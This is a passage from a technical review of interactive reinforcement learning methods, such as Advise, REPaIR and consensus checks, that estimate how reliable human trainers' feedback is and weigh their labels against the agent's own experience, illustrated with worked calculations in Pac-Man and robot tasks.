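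Ĉ has some random error because it depends mostly on recent visits. If C were 0.8, each pair estimate were exactly 0 or 1, and visits were independent, Ĉ would vary around its average with a standard deviation of 0.04. The 2019 method used a base learning rate of 1/16, scaled up or down by how a state's Q-values and label count compared with their running averages. At the base rate, the same calculation gives a standard deviation of 0.07.

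### Why the average is biased while the agent is still learning

Averaging removes random errors, but not the bias towards 0.5 that affects any raw agreement rate. Suppose many pairs have one label each, the experience policy gives every labelled action 60%, and exactly 60% of those actions are optimal. A trainer with C = 0.8 calls 56% of them "right" (0.6 · 0.8 + 0.4 · 0.2). Each "right" label produces an estimate of 1 and each "wrong" label an estimate of 0, so the average is 0.56.

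The labels contain enough information for a much better estimate. If the agent fit a single value of C to all the pairs together, it would solve 0.6C + 0.4(1−C) = 0.56 and find C = 0.8. The 2021 method can't do this because it makes an estimate for each pair before combining them, and in doing so replaces "60% likely to be optimal" with a definite yes or no.

The bias shrinks as the agent's judgement improves, so estimates that were too cautious early in training can approach the true values later. This is more useful for finding out afterwards which trainers were reliable than for guiding the agent in its first games.

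### Treating exploration probabilities as beliefs

Both update formulas need the probability, based on reward alone, that an action is optimal. Yamagata and colleagues use the Boltzmann probabilities from Q-learning, with the temperature τ fixed at 1.5. Those probabilities describe how often the agent would try each action, not how sure it should be that the action is optimal.

*Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) illustrates the difference with two actions whose estimated values are 0 and 2. If both estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the probability that the first action is better is 8%. If the first estimate's standard deviation is 5 instead, that probability is 35%. The Boltzmann rule ignores the standard deviations and, with a temperature of 1, chooses the first action with a probability of 12% in both cases. *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (2017)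 identifies the same flaw and proposes a version with a separate learning rate for each action to address it.

Griffith and colleagues had a better starting point because the probabilities they took from Bayesian Q-learning, though overconfident, were meant to measure how likely each action was to be optimal.

The choice of temperature can reverse the estimate of a trainer's consistency. With Q-values of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the agent gives "up" a probability of 52% at τ = 1.5 but only 38% at τ = 3. If the trainer labels "up" as right once and makes no other comment in that state, enough passes move the pair's estimate towards 1 at the lower temperature and towards 0 at the higher one, even though the learned values and the label are the same. This can't happen with only two actions, because the action with the higher Q-value always has a probability above one half.

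In Pac-Man, the more common problem is probably excessive certainty. Suppose a move leads to a capture the first time the agent tries it, and the Q-values of the other three moves are still 0. The loss of 500 points lowers the move's Q-value to about −25, and at τ = 1.5 its Boltzmann probability falls to about 1 in 50 million. If the ghost's movements are partly random, one capture is far too little evidence for such a low probability. If the trainer has only praised the move, the agent treats the praise as wrong, however often it is repeated. The large magnitude of the Q-value also gives this conclusion a large weight in the average.

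More play usually corrects such errors, but slowly if the agent now avoids a good move. Labels could encourage the agent to try that move again, but only if Ĉ is high enough to give them some influence.

### Why the Q-values have to start near zero

Yamagata and colleagues acknowledge that the sum of absolute Q-values works as a proxy for experience only if an untrained agent's Q-values are close to zero. They leave a better measure to future work.

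The condition rules out starting every Q-value high, a common way to encourage exploration by making untried actions look attractive. If each Q-value in Pac-Man started at 500, a state with four moves would have a sum of 2,000 before the agent had played. Most values would then fall as the agent learned, so the estimates made with the least experience would get the most weight.

Even if values start at zero, a large sum doesn't mean that the actions differ in value. Four moves each worth 300 points have a sum of 1,200, but their values give no reason to prefer any of them, and a "right" label on one sends its estimate to 0. Conversely, a state's values may be well established but close to zero because wins and losses balance. The agent then gives its estimates there almost no weight, even though they may clearly identify the best move.

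A measure based on how many times the agent had tried each action and how much the Q-values differ would avoid both problems. In the published experiments, the simple version works partly because the rewards for winning and the penalties for losing are so large. By the time the Q-values in a state are in the hundreds, the agent has usually seen how several games end from that state.

### Eight trainers with different consistencies

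Yamagata and colleagues tested the method in the same 5 × 5 Pac-Man game that Griffith and colleagues used. To make simulated trainers, they trained a Q-learning agent for 10,000 games and checked that it always cleared the board. The trainers treated this agent's preferred move in each state as the correct one, then flipped some of the labels to produce the chosen consistency C. Each trainer commented on a move with probability L = 0.2. The results for each condition are averages over 200 trials of 2,000 games.

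In the first experiment, eight trainers with C values spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.9 labelled the same agent. The agent estimated each trainer's consistency separately and multiplied their feedback policies together, which amounts to adding up their labels with a different weight for each trainer.

The next table shows why separate weights matter so much for this group. The last two columns give how much one label shifts an action's log-odds in the correct direction, on average. A negative number means the trainer's labels mislead the agent on average. These values were calculated for an agent with the stated weights, not measured in the experiment.

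| True C | Correct label weight | Average gain with the correct weight | Average gain with Ĉ fixed at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.39 | 0.83 | −0.83 |
| 0.3 | −0.85 | 0.34 | −0.55 |
| 0.4 | −0.41 | 0.08 | −0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.76 | 1.11 |
| All eight | | 4.26 | 1.11 |

With Ĉ fixed at 0.8, the labels from the trainers with C = 0.2 and C = 0.8 cancel out on average, as do those from the 0.3 and 0.7 trainers and the 0.4 and 0.6 trainers. Only the best trainer's labels have a net effect on average. With the correct weights, the agent reverses the labels of the three trainers who are usually wrong, so their labels help too. One label from each of the eight trainers then provides nearly four times as much evidence on average as it does with Ĉ fixed at 0.8.

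The results agree with this calculation. The agent that estimated consistency clearly outperformed both the agent with Ĉ fixed at 0.8 and an agent that learned from reward alone. All eight estimates moved towards their true values, including those below one half.

The estimates are averages over 200 trials, so they don't show how much Ĉ varies within a single trial. This variation matters most for trainers with C near 0.5, because Ĉ can cross 0.5 and reverse the effect of every stored label from that trainer at once. The effect is small when Ĉ is close to 0.5. A net label count of 5 multiplies an action's odds by 2.7 at Ĉ = 0.55 and divides them by 2.7 at Ĉ = 0.45.

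The fixed value of 0.8 was also a weak baseline, since it was wrong for seven of the eight trainers and had the wrong sign for three of them. Anyone who used a fixed value with a real group would probably try to remove the unreliable trainers first. Yamagata and colleagues suggest using the estimates for this, and add that a low estimate may mean the reward function needs attention instead.

### One trainer at a time

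In the second set of experiments, the agent had only one trainer, again with L = 0.2. When the agent estimated C, it learned faster the further the trainer's true consistency was from 0.5, in either direction. Trainers with C = 0.2 and C = 0.8 gave very similar results, because the agent reverses the labels from the C = 0.2 trainer once its estimate settles near 0.2.

Feedback from the trainer with C = 0.2 could have been useful, but fixing Ĉ at 0.8 made it harmful, and the agent had to rely on reward to correct the resulting errors.

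The fixed value matched the true consistency of the trainer with C = 0.8, so that trainer provides the fairest test of how much estimating C slows learning. Yamagata and colleagues report that their method learned nearly as fast as an agent that knew the true consistency. Estimating C therefore slows learning slightly when the trainer is reliable, but helps a great deal when the trainer is much worse than expected.

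The published graphs also compare the single trainers with the group of eight, but some of the group's advantage must come from the number of labels rather than their quality. Eight trainers at L = 0.2 supply 1.6 labels per move on average, and at least one of them comments on 83% of moves, compared with 20% for a single trainer.

Every trainer in these experiments had one fixed error rate and made independent mistakes, as the method assumes. People are often reliable in some situations and not in others, which an overall average doesn't show. Yamagata and colleagues propose estimating C separately for different groups of states, which could show that a trainer is good at collecting pellets but bad at avoiding the ghost. Each group would need many labelled pairs, because the estimate from any one pair is still likely to be close to 0 or 1.

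## What does the 2025 method change?

The 2021 method makes a crude estimate of C for each state-action pair and then averages the estimates. Erskine and colleagues instead keep one probability distribution over each trainer's consistency and fit it to the labels from all states together. Their agent also starts with a strong prior that every trainer is right about 90% of the time, rather than starting at Ĉ = 0.5.

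### A distribution over C

The agent's belief about a trainer is a beta distribution, Beta(m, n), which can be read as a record of m correct labels and n incorrect ones. Its mean is m/(m+n), and it narrows as the counts grow. For each state, the agent also has a belief about which action is optimal. The prior for that belief is the experience policy, so reward affects the calculation before any label does.

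An exact calculation would have to consider every combination of optimal actions across all the labelled states. Erskine and colleagues instead use variational inference, which looks for the best approximation of a simpler form. They treat the beliefs about actions and the beliefs about trainers as independent, and update each in turn while holding the other fixed.

### The loop

At the start, the probability p(a) that an action is optimal equals E(a), its probability under the experience policy. The program then repeats four steps:

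1. It counts the expected number of correct labels. A "right" label on action a adds p(a) to the correct count K and 1 − p(a) to the incorrect count M. A "wrong" label does the reverse. The counts run over every state the trainer has labelled.
2. It updates the trainer's distribution to Beta(90 + K, 10 + M).
3. It computes the expected label weight, the average of ln(C/(1−C)) under that distribution. This equals ψ(90 + K) − ψ(10 + M), where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. For all but small x, ψ(x) is close to ln(x − ½).
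4. It recalculates each p(a) as E(a) · e^(weight · Δ(a)), rescaled to sum to 1. With several trainers, the exponent is the sum of their weighted net label counts.

The loop stops when the weights settle or after a maximum number of passes. The agent then draws its next action from the final p.

The worked example from the first section illustrates the loop. The Q-values favour going up, and the trainer has given five labels: one "wrong" for going up, two "right" for going right, and one "right" and one "wrong" for going left. If these are the trainer's only labels so far, the calculation runs as follows.

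| Pass | Labels counted as correct, out of 5 | Mean of the distribution over C | Label weight | Probability of going right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.900 | | 27% |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.876 | 1.99 | 98% |
| 2 | 4.0 | 0.895 | 2.18 | 99% |
| 3 | 4.0 | 0.895 | 2.18 | 99% |

On the first pass, the agent grades the trainer's five labels using only its own experience and finds only two correct. But the prior counts as 100 imaginary labels, so the weight on the trainer's labels stays high and the five real labels reverse the agent's preference. On the second pass, the agent grades the same labels against the belief they have just produced, and the trainer's score doubles.

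The loop recounts every stored label each time it runs, so it can correct early misjudgements. If the agent counts a "right" label as mostly correct and later learns from reward that the action is bad, the next run counts that label as a mistake. The 2021 method's running average can't revise old estimates, only reduce their influence as new ones are added.

Pooling also removes the bias towards 0.5 that came from averaging separate estimates, as long as the experience policy's probabilities are accurate and there are enough labels to outweigh the prior.

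### The cost of a confident prior

Beta(90, 10) has a standard deviation of 0.03, so a trainer's C of 0.3 is 20 standard deviations below the mean. The earlier figure of 200 labels for such a trainer assumes that the agent can check every label perfectly.

Real experience is a less reliable check, so the number rises sharply. The values in the next table come from solving the loop's equations, not from an experiment. They assume that each label falls in a different state with two actions, and that the experience policy is right as often as its probabilities imply.

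| Probability that experience gives the better action | Labels needed to bring the mean down to 0.5 at C = 0.3 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 200 |
| 90% | 313 |
| 80% | 556 |
| 70% | 1,250 |
| 60% | 5,000 |
| 50% | no number is enough |

Until the mean reaches 0.5, the agent treats this trainer's labels as evidence for the wrong actions. A trainer who labels one move per game supplies 1,000 labels in 1,000 games, so the delay can last for a large part of training.

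The neutral prior Beta(1, 1), which treats every value of C as equally likely, also causes a problem. An untrained agent with four actions gives each a 25% chance of being optimal, so it treats a first "right" label as probably mistaken, and the loop lowers the praised action's probability to 14%. An exact calculation would leave it at 25%, because a trainer about whom nothing is known is as likely to mislead as to help.

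Liu, Peng and Ihler had already studied this choice in *Variational Inference for Crowdsourcing*. They used almost the same updates to combine answers from online workers, and found that performance "critically depends" on the prior over the workers' reliability. Symmetric priors such as Beta(1, 1) often did badly when each question had few answers. In simulations, Beta(2, 1), which slightly favours reliable workers, did nearly as well as using the true distribution of reliability as the prior.

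Beta(2, 1) has a mean of 0.67 and counts as three labels, compared with 100 for Beta(90, 10). With perfect checking, three labels from the C = 0.3 trainer would bring its mean below 0.5 on average. Those results come from crowds, where workers can expose each other's mistakes. An agent with one trainer and no experience has nothing to check the trainer's labels against, so a weak prior would leave it easy to mislead in the first few games. Erskine and colleagues report only Beta(90, 10), so their experiments don't show whether a prior between the two would work better.

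The counts also never shrink, which makes it hard for the agent to detect that a trainer has changed. Suppose a trainer gives 1,000 labels at C = 0.9 and then drops to C = 0.3. Even if the agent could check every label perfectly, the mean would take another 2,200 labels to fall to 0.5. The 2021 method discounts old evidence at every visit and would react much sooner.

### How labels confirm their own trainer

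Suppose an agent has no experience and gives four actions equal probabilities. The first label has a weight of about 2.24, which multiplies or divides the labeled action's odds by about 9. A "right" label raises the action's probability to about 76%, so the agent counts the label as 76% correct. A "wrong" label lowers the probability to about 3%, so the agent counts the label as 97% correct. Both figures are the same whether the trainer is an expert or is wrong four times in five.

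With two actions, the estimate stays near 0.9 however many isolated labels arrive, because each counts as about 90% correct, which matches the agent's initial belief.

With four actions, isolated labels carry a little information, because a trainer who praises most of an untrained agent's moves is probably unreliable. A single "right" lowers the mean from 0.900 to 0.899 and a single "wrong" raises it to 0.901. A surplus of praise can therefore pull the estimate down without contradicting anything, but it does so slowly. Suppose two trainers each label one randomly chosen action in 100 different states:

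| True C | "Right" labels out of 100 | Estimated mean | Mean if the agent could check every label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 35 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 65 | 0.80 | 0.55 |

The second trainer's labels should have a weight of −1.39, but the agent gives them +1.37, which is nearly the right magnitude with the wrong sign.

Repetition makes the problem worse. Suppose a trainer calls one bad action "right" 20 times, as a person with a fixed opinion would. If the agent has no experience of that action, the labels make it almost certain that the action is optimal. It then counts all 20 labels as correct, and the mean rises to 0.92.

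Disagreement lowers the estimate faster. One source of disagreement is the trainer's other labels in the same state, because the method allows only one optimal action. Suppose a trainer labels each of four actions once and gets all of them wrong, with three "right" labels and one "wrong". The three actions labeled "right" can't all be optimal, so each has a probability of about a third. The agent counts two of the four labels as correct, which is too many but still few enough to lower the mean. If the trainer gets all four right, the agent counts 3.9 as correct.

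If three trainers criticise an action that a fourth has praised, the agent gives the praise less than a 1% chance of being correct. Experience can also outweigh a label. If reward has given an action a 99.9% chance of being optimal, a single "wrong" label lowers that only to 99%, and the agent counts the label as a mistake.

A similar problem occurs when the reward signal may be unreliable. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning to Trust Experience* that a learner can settle stably on confident but wrong beliefs if its beliefs shape its later data and it can't observe which feedback is reliable.

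### Does modelling uncertainty add robustness?

Erskine and colleagues give two reasons for using variational inference. It can include prior knowledge, and it represents uncertainty about C, which they expect to make the method more robust when labels are scarce. The second reason is doubtful, because in this method a less certain belief about C gives each label more weight.

Beta(90, 10) and Beta(9, 1) both have a mean of 0.9, but the second is much more spread out. An agent that knew C was exactly 0.9 would use a weight of 2.20. The expected weight is 2.24 under Beta(90, 10) and 2.72 under Beta(9, 1).

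This happens because the label weight rises more steeply as C approaches 1. Raising C from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 2.40 to the weight, while lowering it by the same amount, to 0.81, subtracts only 0.75. When the method averages over both possibilities, the higher value of C therefore has more effect on the result.

An exact Bayesian calculation does the opposite. For a single label, only the mean of C matters, so both priors multiply the odds by 9. For repeated labels, uncertainty lowers their total weight, because an unreliable trainer may have made the same mistake each time. The table, calculated from the formulas, compares this exact calculation with the loop's result for "right" labels on one of four otherwise equal actions.

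| Belief about C | One label, exact | One label, loop | Two labels, exact | Two labels, loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.9 | 9 | 9 | 81 | 81 |
| Beta(90, 10) | 9 | 9.3 | 74 | 91 |
| Beta(9, 1) | 9 | 12.5 | 45 | about 330 |

Each entry is the factor by which the labels multiply the odds of the praised action. Compared with a known C, two labels under Beta(9, 1) should count for about half as much, but in the loop they count for four times as much.

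The cause is that the approximation treats beliefs about actions and beliefs about trainers as independent. They are linked, because if the praised action is bad, the trainer must have been wrong twice and is probably unreliable. *Crowd Labeling* (2013), a survey of methods for combining workers' answers, notes that this kind of approximation generally tends to underestimate the variance of the true distribution.

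A vaguer prior makes the agent react more strongly at first and recover faster once evidence against the trainer appears. One label that is certainly wrong lowers the weight by 1 under Beta(9, 1), from 2.72 to 1.72, but by only 0.1 under Beta(90, 10).

The overconfidence may also do little harm in practice. Liu and colleagues found that this approximation made about as few errors as belief propagation, which averages over each worker's reliability more carefully. However, they scored only the most probable answer to each question, and even badly exaggerating the probabilities need not change which answer is most probable. Advise draws its actions from the probabilities, so exaggeration directly reduces exploration. With Beta(90, 10), the exaggeration is small, but the method responds slowly to bad trainers.

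### Estimating C against knowing it

Erskine and colleagues tested their estimates in the 5 × 5 Pac-Man game, without the active queries that they introduce in the same paper. One agent estimated C, and the other kept Ĉ fixed at 0.8. The true value of C was 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2. They averaged the results of 50 trials of 1,000 games for each agent.

The agent with C fixed at 0.8 did poorly when the true value was different. The agent that estimated C did well at all four levels, including the two below 0.5, so the labels and rewards from 1,000 games were enough to overcome the optimistic prior. But the agent with the fixed value got the best result when the true C was 0.8. Erskine and colleagues conclude that a known consistency is better than an estimated one.

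The 2021 experiments gave a similar result, as Yamagata and colleagues' agent was slightly slower than one that knew C. *Learning to Trust* (2025) found a similar pattern with a different kind of help, in which a suggester of varying quality recommends an action at every step. Agents that assumed the suggester's true quality did best, and wrong assumptions notably reduced performance.

It isn't clear why estimating C should hurt performance when C is 0.8. The prior mean of 0.9 is a slight overestimate, and an overestimate sped up learning in the same game in the 2013 experiment. One possible explanation is that correct labels can look like mistakes because the loop, like the 2021 method, uses Boltzmann probabilities as if they were beliefs. Suppose the agent has tried two moves once each, and an unlucky capture has left one Q-value at −25 while the other is near zero. At a temperature of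 1.5 and a weight of 2.24, it would take eight "right" labels to bring the unlucky move back above even odds. Until then, the agent treats those labels as evidence that the trainer is inconsistent.

The same paper contains a better measure of belief, but uses it only to choose which actions to ask about. It treats each Q-value as uncertain, with a standard deviation that shrinks with the square root of the number of tries, and calculates the probability that each action's value is the highest. With the variance of 5,000 that Erskine and colleagues use in a later insulin-dosing experiment, the unlucky move would still have a 40% chance of being the better one. Using these probabilities in the loop as well would make experience a fairer way to assess the trainer, although nobody appears to have tested this.

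The paper's other experiments provide little evidence about estimation. In Pac-Man with four trainers (C = 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3), agents with feedback learned faster than an agent without it, and those that asked about their most uncertain actions learned fastest. The insulin experiment, on three simulated patients with diabetes, gave the same ranking with five trainers. But every agent with feedback estimated C, so the results can't separate the benefit of the estimates from that of the labels themselves. No experiment compared the new method with the one from 2021.

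Active queries may even make it harder to judge trainers. The agent asks about actions whose value it can't determine, because a label helps the policy most there, but its own experience is also least useful for checking those labels. With several trainers, the agent can still compare their answers to the same question, but with only one, it has little evidence to correct its prior about the trainer. Mixing in a few questions about actions the agent already understands would test the trainer directly, though it would use up some labels on questions that teach the agent nothing new about the game.

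### Simulated trainers and work since 2025

All the trainers in these experiments were programs that randomly flipped labels at a fixed rate. Erskine and colleagues acknowledge that real people could introduce biases, and they plan to collect human data. They also acknowledge the limitation of using tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for every state-action pair and doesn't scale to large problems.

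With little change, the beta distributions could represent a trainer who praises too readily. Liu and colleagues gave each worker two distributions, one for questions whose true answer is yes and one for those whose answer is no. On a set of bird photographs that 39 workers had labelled, this was significantly more accurate than a single reliability per worker. Advise could use the same method, but it would need enough labels to learn two numbers instead of one.

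As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct follow-up to the 2025 method. The closest recent work is *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026), which gives each trainer a trust value that can be positive, near zero or negative. A negative value reverses the trainer's judgements, as a C below one half does in Advise. The trainers compare pairs of longer behaviours, and the agent has no reward of its own. It learns a reward function from the comparisons and uses that function to judge the trainers while still learning it.

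The familiar mirror-image ambiguity remains, because reversing the learned reward and all the trust values gives exactly the same predictions. Hosseini and colleagues resolve it by starting with a reward of zero and equal trust in every trainer, so the majority decides the direction of the first step. The program found the correct direction in all 200 simulated runs with three reliable trainers and one who systematically gave reversed answers, but never found it with one reliable trainer and three reversed ones.

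The 2025 agent faces the same danger early on, because it gives all its trainers the same prior. Suppose three unreliable trainers praise a bad action and a reliable one criticises it. With four actions and no experience, the agent treats each piece of praise as 97% likely to be correct and the criticism as 3% likely. It will eventually receive reward from the game, unlike the program in the 2026 study. That reward can reverse these judgements if the agent tries the other actions often enough to learn their value.

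## What other ways are there to check labels against experience?

The 2021 and 2025 methods use experience to estimate how often a trainer is right, then give all of that trainer's labels the same weight. In other methods, the agent skips this estimate and uses experience to decide directly whether to follow a label, or how much to listen to the trainer in a particular state. Some can handle a trainer who is reliable in one part of a task and always wrong in another.

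### Filtering labels by the score of the episode

REPaIR (Revision Estimation from Partially Incorrect Resources) corrects labels before policy shaping uses them. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz introduced it in their 2020 paper *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*. They argue that a trainer's mistakes often cluster in certain states. For example, a person who doesn't know how far a robot's arm can bend may praise impossible moves near its joint limits but label moves correctly everywhere else.

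The agent judges each label by the return, which is the total reward of a whole episode. For every labelled state-action pair, it remembers R(s,a), the highest return of any episode that included the pair. After each episode it rescales this number:

x = (R(s,a) − lowest R) / (highest R − lowest R)

The lowest and highest values come from all the pairs recorded so far. The trust in a "right" label is x, and the trust in a "wrong" label is 1 − x. The agent keeps a label if its trust is at or above an upper threshold, reverses it if the trust is at or below a lower threshold, and discards it otherwise. For policy shaping, Kessler Faulkner and colleagues set the upper threshold to 0.35 and the lower one to 0.05, and left Ĉ at 0.8.

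Here is an example with invented returns, in which the highest recorded value is 90 and the lowest is −110.

| Best return for the pair | x | A "right" label becomes | A "wrong" label becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 0.97 | "right" | "right" (reversed) |
| 50 | 0.80 | "right" | discarded |
| −10 | 0.50 | "right" | "wrong" |
| −70 | 0.20 | discarded | "wrong" |
| −104 | 0.03 | "wrong" (reversed) | "wrong" |

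In the top and bottom rows, the result is the same whatever the trainer said. The trainer can freely influence the result only when x is between 0.35 and 0.65. Outside that range, a label can at most repeat what the returns already suggest. Advise then multiplies it by an experience policy learned from the same rewards, which counts those rewards twice and breaks the independence condition behind the multiplication.

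### What the best return leaves out

A high return shows that an action didn't ruin the episode, but not that the action was optimal. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues make a similar point when they explain the formula, saying that an action that has led to one of the higher returns should not be catastrophic.

Their simulated task shows the difference. The agent has to put four objects in one bin and two in another, then end the episode. It loses 1 point per step, earns 100 for ending at the right moment, and loses 10 for ending at the wrong one. The quickest success scores 94. An agent that puts an object in a bin and needlessly takes it out again can still score 92. With a lowest recorded return of −10, the needless removal has an x of 0.98, so the filter changes a correct label of "wrong" to "right".

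The formula has the same timing problem, because it does worse before the first success. Ending the episode immediately loses 10 points and every other failure loses more, so ending immediately has the best return so far. The formula therefore gives a correct "wrong" label on that action a trust of 0, and the agent reverses the label. One successful episode raises the highest return, and the formula then corrects the trust the next time the agent tries the action.

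Objects in this task always go where the agent puts them. In a game that involves chance, such as Pac-Man, one lucky escape would permanently give a reckless move a high score, because the agent keeps only the best return.

### Sixty combinations of trainer and assumed value

To test the filter, Kessler Faulkner and colleagues chose 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the states at random and gave correct labels only in those states. They compared filtered policy shaping, with Ĉ fixed at 0.8, to ordinary policy shaping at ten values of Ĉ (0.01, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99). Both versions used the separate formula. They scored each 100-episode run by its total reward and averaged 30 runs for each type of trainer.

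| States with correct labels | Values of Ĉ that the filter beat | No significant difference | Values of Ĉ that beat the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 20% | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 40% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 80% | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 100% | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 37 | 11 | 12 |

Filtered policy shaping therefore matched or beat 48 of the 60 combinations. The paper's headline figure of 100% is a looser measure, the share of the six levels at which the filter did at least as well as most of the ten values.

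In this test, a trainer who is wrong in a state is wrong there every time, so no fixed Ĉ works in every state. When 40% of the states have correct labels, an agent with Ĉ above one half learns the wrong behavior in the other 60%, and an agent with Ĉ below one half learns the wrong behavior in the 40% with correct labels. A cautious Ĉ only delays the damage, as it does with any trainer whose labels never change.

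The sweep left out Ĉ = 0.5 because an agent with that value ignores the trainer. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues report that filtered policy shaping beat Q-learning without labels when at least 60% of the states had correct labels, but they report no such lead at 40% or below. The filter's wins at every tested value of Ĉ in the 40% row therefore show that it prevented harm, but an agent that ignored this trainer might have done just as well.

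In the same comparison, REPaIR beat Q-learning only when the labels were fairly good, so the labels themselves probably contributed. REPaIR also credits every labelled step of a successful episode at once, while Q-learning passes the reward back one step at a time. If that difference alone explained the advantage, REPaIR should have beaten Q-learning at every level of label quality.

Unfiltered policy shaping did best when Ĉ was close to the labels' actual quality, whereas in 2013 agents had learned fastest when Ĉ was an overestimate. If a trainer is always wrong in certain states, an overconfident agent will get no later labels that correct it.

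The filter replaces one unknown number with two thresholds. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues say that these depend on the task and the learning method but not on the trainer, which is an advantage if one robot will have many users. The right thresholds can differ a lot, though. The upper threshold was 0.85 for one version of TAMER+RL, a method that combines reward with a learned model of the trainer's feedback, and 0.95 for another. When every label was correct, one version with filtering did worse than five of its ten fixed settings, and the other did worse than six.

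### The filter on a robot

In a small physical test, a robot arm learned to find and grasp a cup on a 4 × 4 grid. The trainer was a camera system that labelled any move towards the cup as good. The gripper completely hid the cup from the camera in 25% of the states and partly hid it in another 12.5%, so the labels were often wrong in those states.

Over 40 episodes, filtered policy shaping scored 1,788 on average, compared with 1,680 for ordinary policy shaping at Ĉ = 0.8 and 1,027 at Ĉ = 0.2. With only five runs of each, the differences were not significant (p = 0.44).

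The thresholds were also stricter here, at 0.95 and 0. The agent keeps a "right" only if x is at least 0.95 and a "wrong" only if x is at most 0.05. Once the filter is running, the agent uses the camera's labels only when they agree with the returns. The trial shows that a real robot can learn with the filter, but it provides little evidence of how much the camera's labels helped.

### Trust that rises and falls with agreement

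*Explore, Exploit or Listen* (Lin, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) compares the trainer's opinion with the agent's current preference instead of looking at returns. The agent searches for an object in mazes modelled on the game Minecraft. A deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values, picks an action based on what the agent sees. A simulated trainer recommends an action in advance instead of labelling one afterwards.

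Apart from some random exploration, the agent follows the advice only if it passes two checks, each with a certain probability. The confidence check passes more often when the network's prediction error is large. The consensus check passes with probability T, which the program adjusts whenever it compares the advice with the network's choice:

- If the two actions agree, it multiplies T by 1.004. If they differ, it multiplies T by 0.998.
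- It also multiplies T by 1.001 when T is below 0.5 and by 0.999 when T is above 0.5, which pulls T gently towards the middle.

T is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1. The published formula takes the larger of T and 1 after an agreement, so a single agreement would restore full trust. Lin and colleagues presumably meant the smaller.

Whether T rises or falls in the long run depends on the agreement rate A. The average change in ln T per comparison is

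A · ln 1.004 + (1−A) · ln 0.998 + ln d

where d is 1.001 or 0.999. Above 0.5, this is positive only if A is more than about 50%. Below 0.5, it is positive if A is more than about 17%. So T climbs to 1 when the trainer and the network agree more than half the time, hovers around 0.5 when they agree between 17% and 50% of the time, and sinks towards 0 when they agree less often than that.

This makes the check a threshold rule rather than an estimate of C. Agreement rates of 60% and 80% both lead to full trust, but getting there from 0.5 takes about 1,170 comparisons at 60% and about 390 at 80%. The next table gives calculated agreement rates for four possible actions, assuming each side's mistakes are independent and fall evenly on the three wrong actions.

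| Network picks the best action | Advice correct 80% of the time | Advice correct 40% of the time | Advice correct 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (untrained) | 25%, T hovers | 25%, T hovers | 25%, T hovers |
| 50% | 43%, T hovers | 30%, T hovers | 20%, T hovers |
| 70% | 58%, T climbs | 34%, T hovers | 16%, T sinks |
| 90% | 73%, T climbs | 38%, T hovers | 12%, T sinks |

An untrained network agrees with good and bad advice equally often, so the wide middle zone helps early on by keeping the agent from rejecting a good trainer. But however long the agent trains, it also keeps following a mediocre trainer about half the time when the confidence check passes. Since T never goes below 0, the agent can learn to ignore a trainer who is usually wrong, but it can't benefit from reversing the advice.

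Trust recovers slowly once it has fallen. In Lin and colleagues' published procedure, the agent requests advice only after both checks pass, so low trust also means few comparisons. If T has fallen to 0.05 and the agreement rate then improves to 80%, it takes about 600 comparisons for T to return to 0.5. Even if the confidence check always passes, collecting those comparisons takes about 4,700 decisions.

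The experiments give little support for the consensus check. With perfect advice on the harder map, the full method learned faster than a network without a trainer, but the check slightly reduced the benefit. With less accurate advice, the check seemed to cancel the advantage of having a trainer. Lin and colleagues call its value "unclear". They note that a few runs where the agent ran out of time could pull down the average, and that their simulated trainer made implausible mistakes, such as repeatedly sending the agent into a wall. Each average came from only 20 training sessions.

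### Agreement with several policies

An agent's current favourite action is a shaky standard, because it may be wrong and because other actions may be just as good. Two years before Advise, Sridharan (2011), in *Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Interaction with Non-expert Humans in Agent Domains*, used several policies instead. The agent trains a number of policies on reward alone and keeps the best few. It also learns a separate policy from the trainer's praise and criticism, and measures how often that policy picks the same action as each of the others. The weight of the trainer's feedback is the average match, with better policies counting for more:

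w = (sum of performance × match) / (sum of performance)

In Tetris, performance is the number of lines cleared. If three policies clear 100, 60 and 40 lines and match the trainer's policy 90%, 50% and 30% of the time, w is 0.66. The plain average is lower, at 0.57, because it gives the weaker policies, which match the trainer's less often, as much weight as the best one.

The agent then adds w times the human feedback to the reward signal when it chooses an action. This makes the method closer to treating feedback as reward than to policy shaping. Like T, w can't be negative.

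Sridharan tested it with four people who had little experience of the tasks. In Tetris, they gave about two pieces of feedback per game, and the agent cleared significantly more lines than one without a trainer. It also did better than an agent that reduced the weight of human feedback after every game. For these four people, at least, checking the feedback worked better than reducing its weight on a schedule.

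In the second task, a team of simulated footballers tried to keep the ball from their opponents, and the participants deliberately made about one comment in ten wrong. Human feedback still helped, especially when the program credited each comment to the actions around half a second earlier, a delay based on measured reaction times. The late labels in Mountain Car need the same correction. However, one wrong comment in ten is a mild test, and Sridharan didn't try a trainer who was wrong most of the time.

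### Different trust in different states

The consensus check and Sridharan's weight each give the trainer one level of trust for the whole task, as Ĉ does. Scherf, Turan and Koert, in *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2022), give the trainer a separate level in each state. Their method, LUNAA, again deals with recommended actions. It calculates three scores between 0 and 1 and uses the lowest as its trust in the advice:

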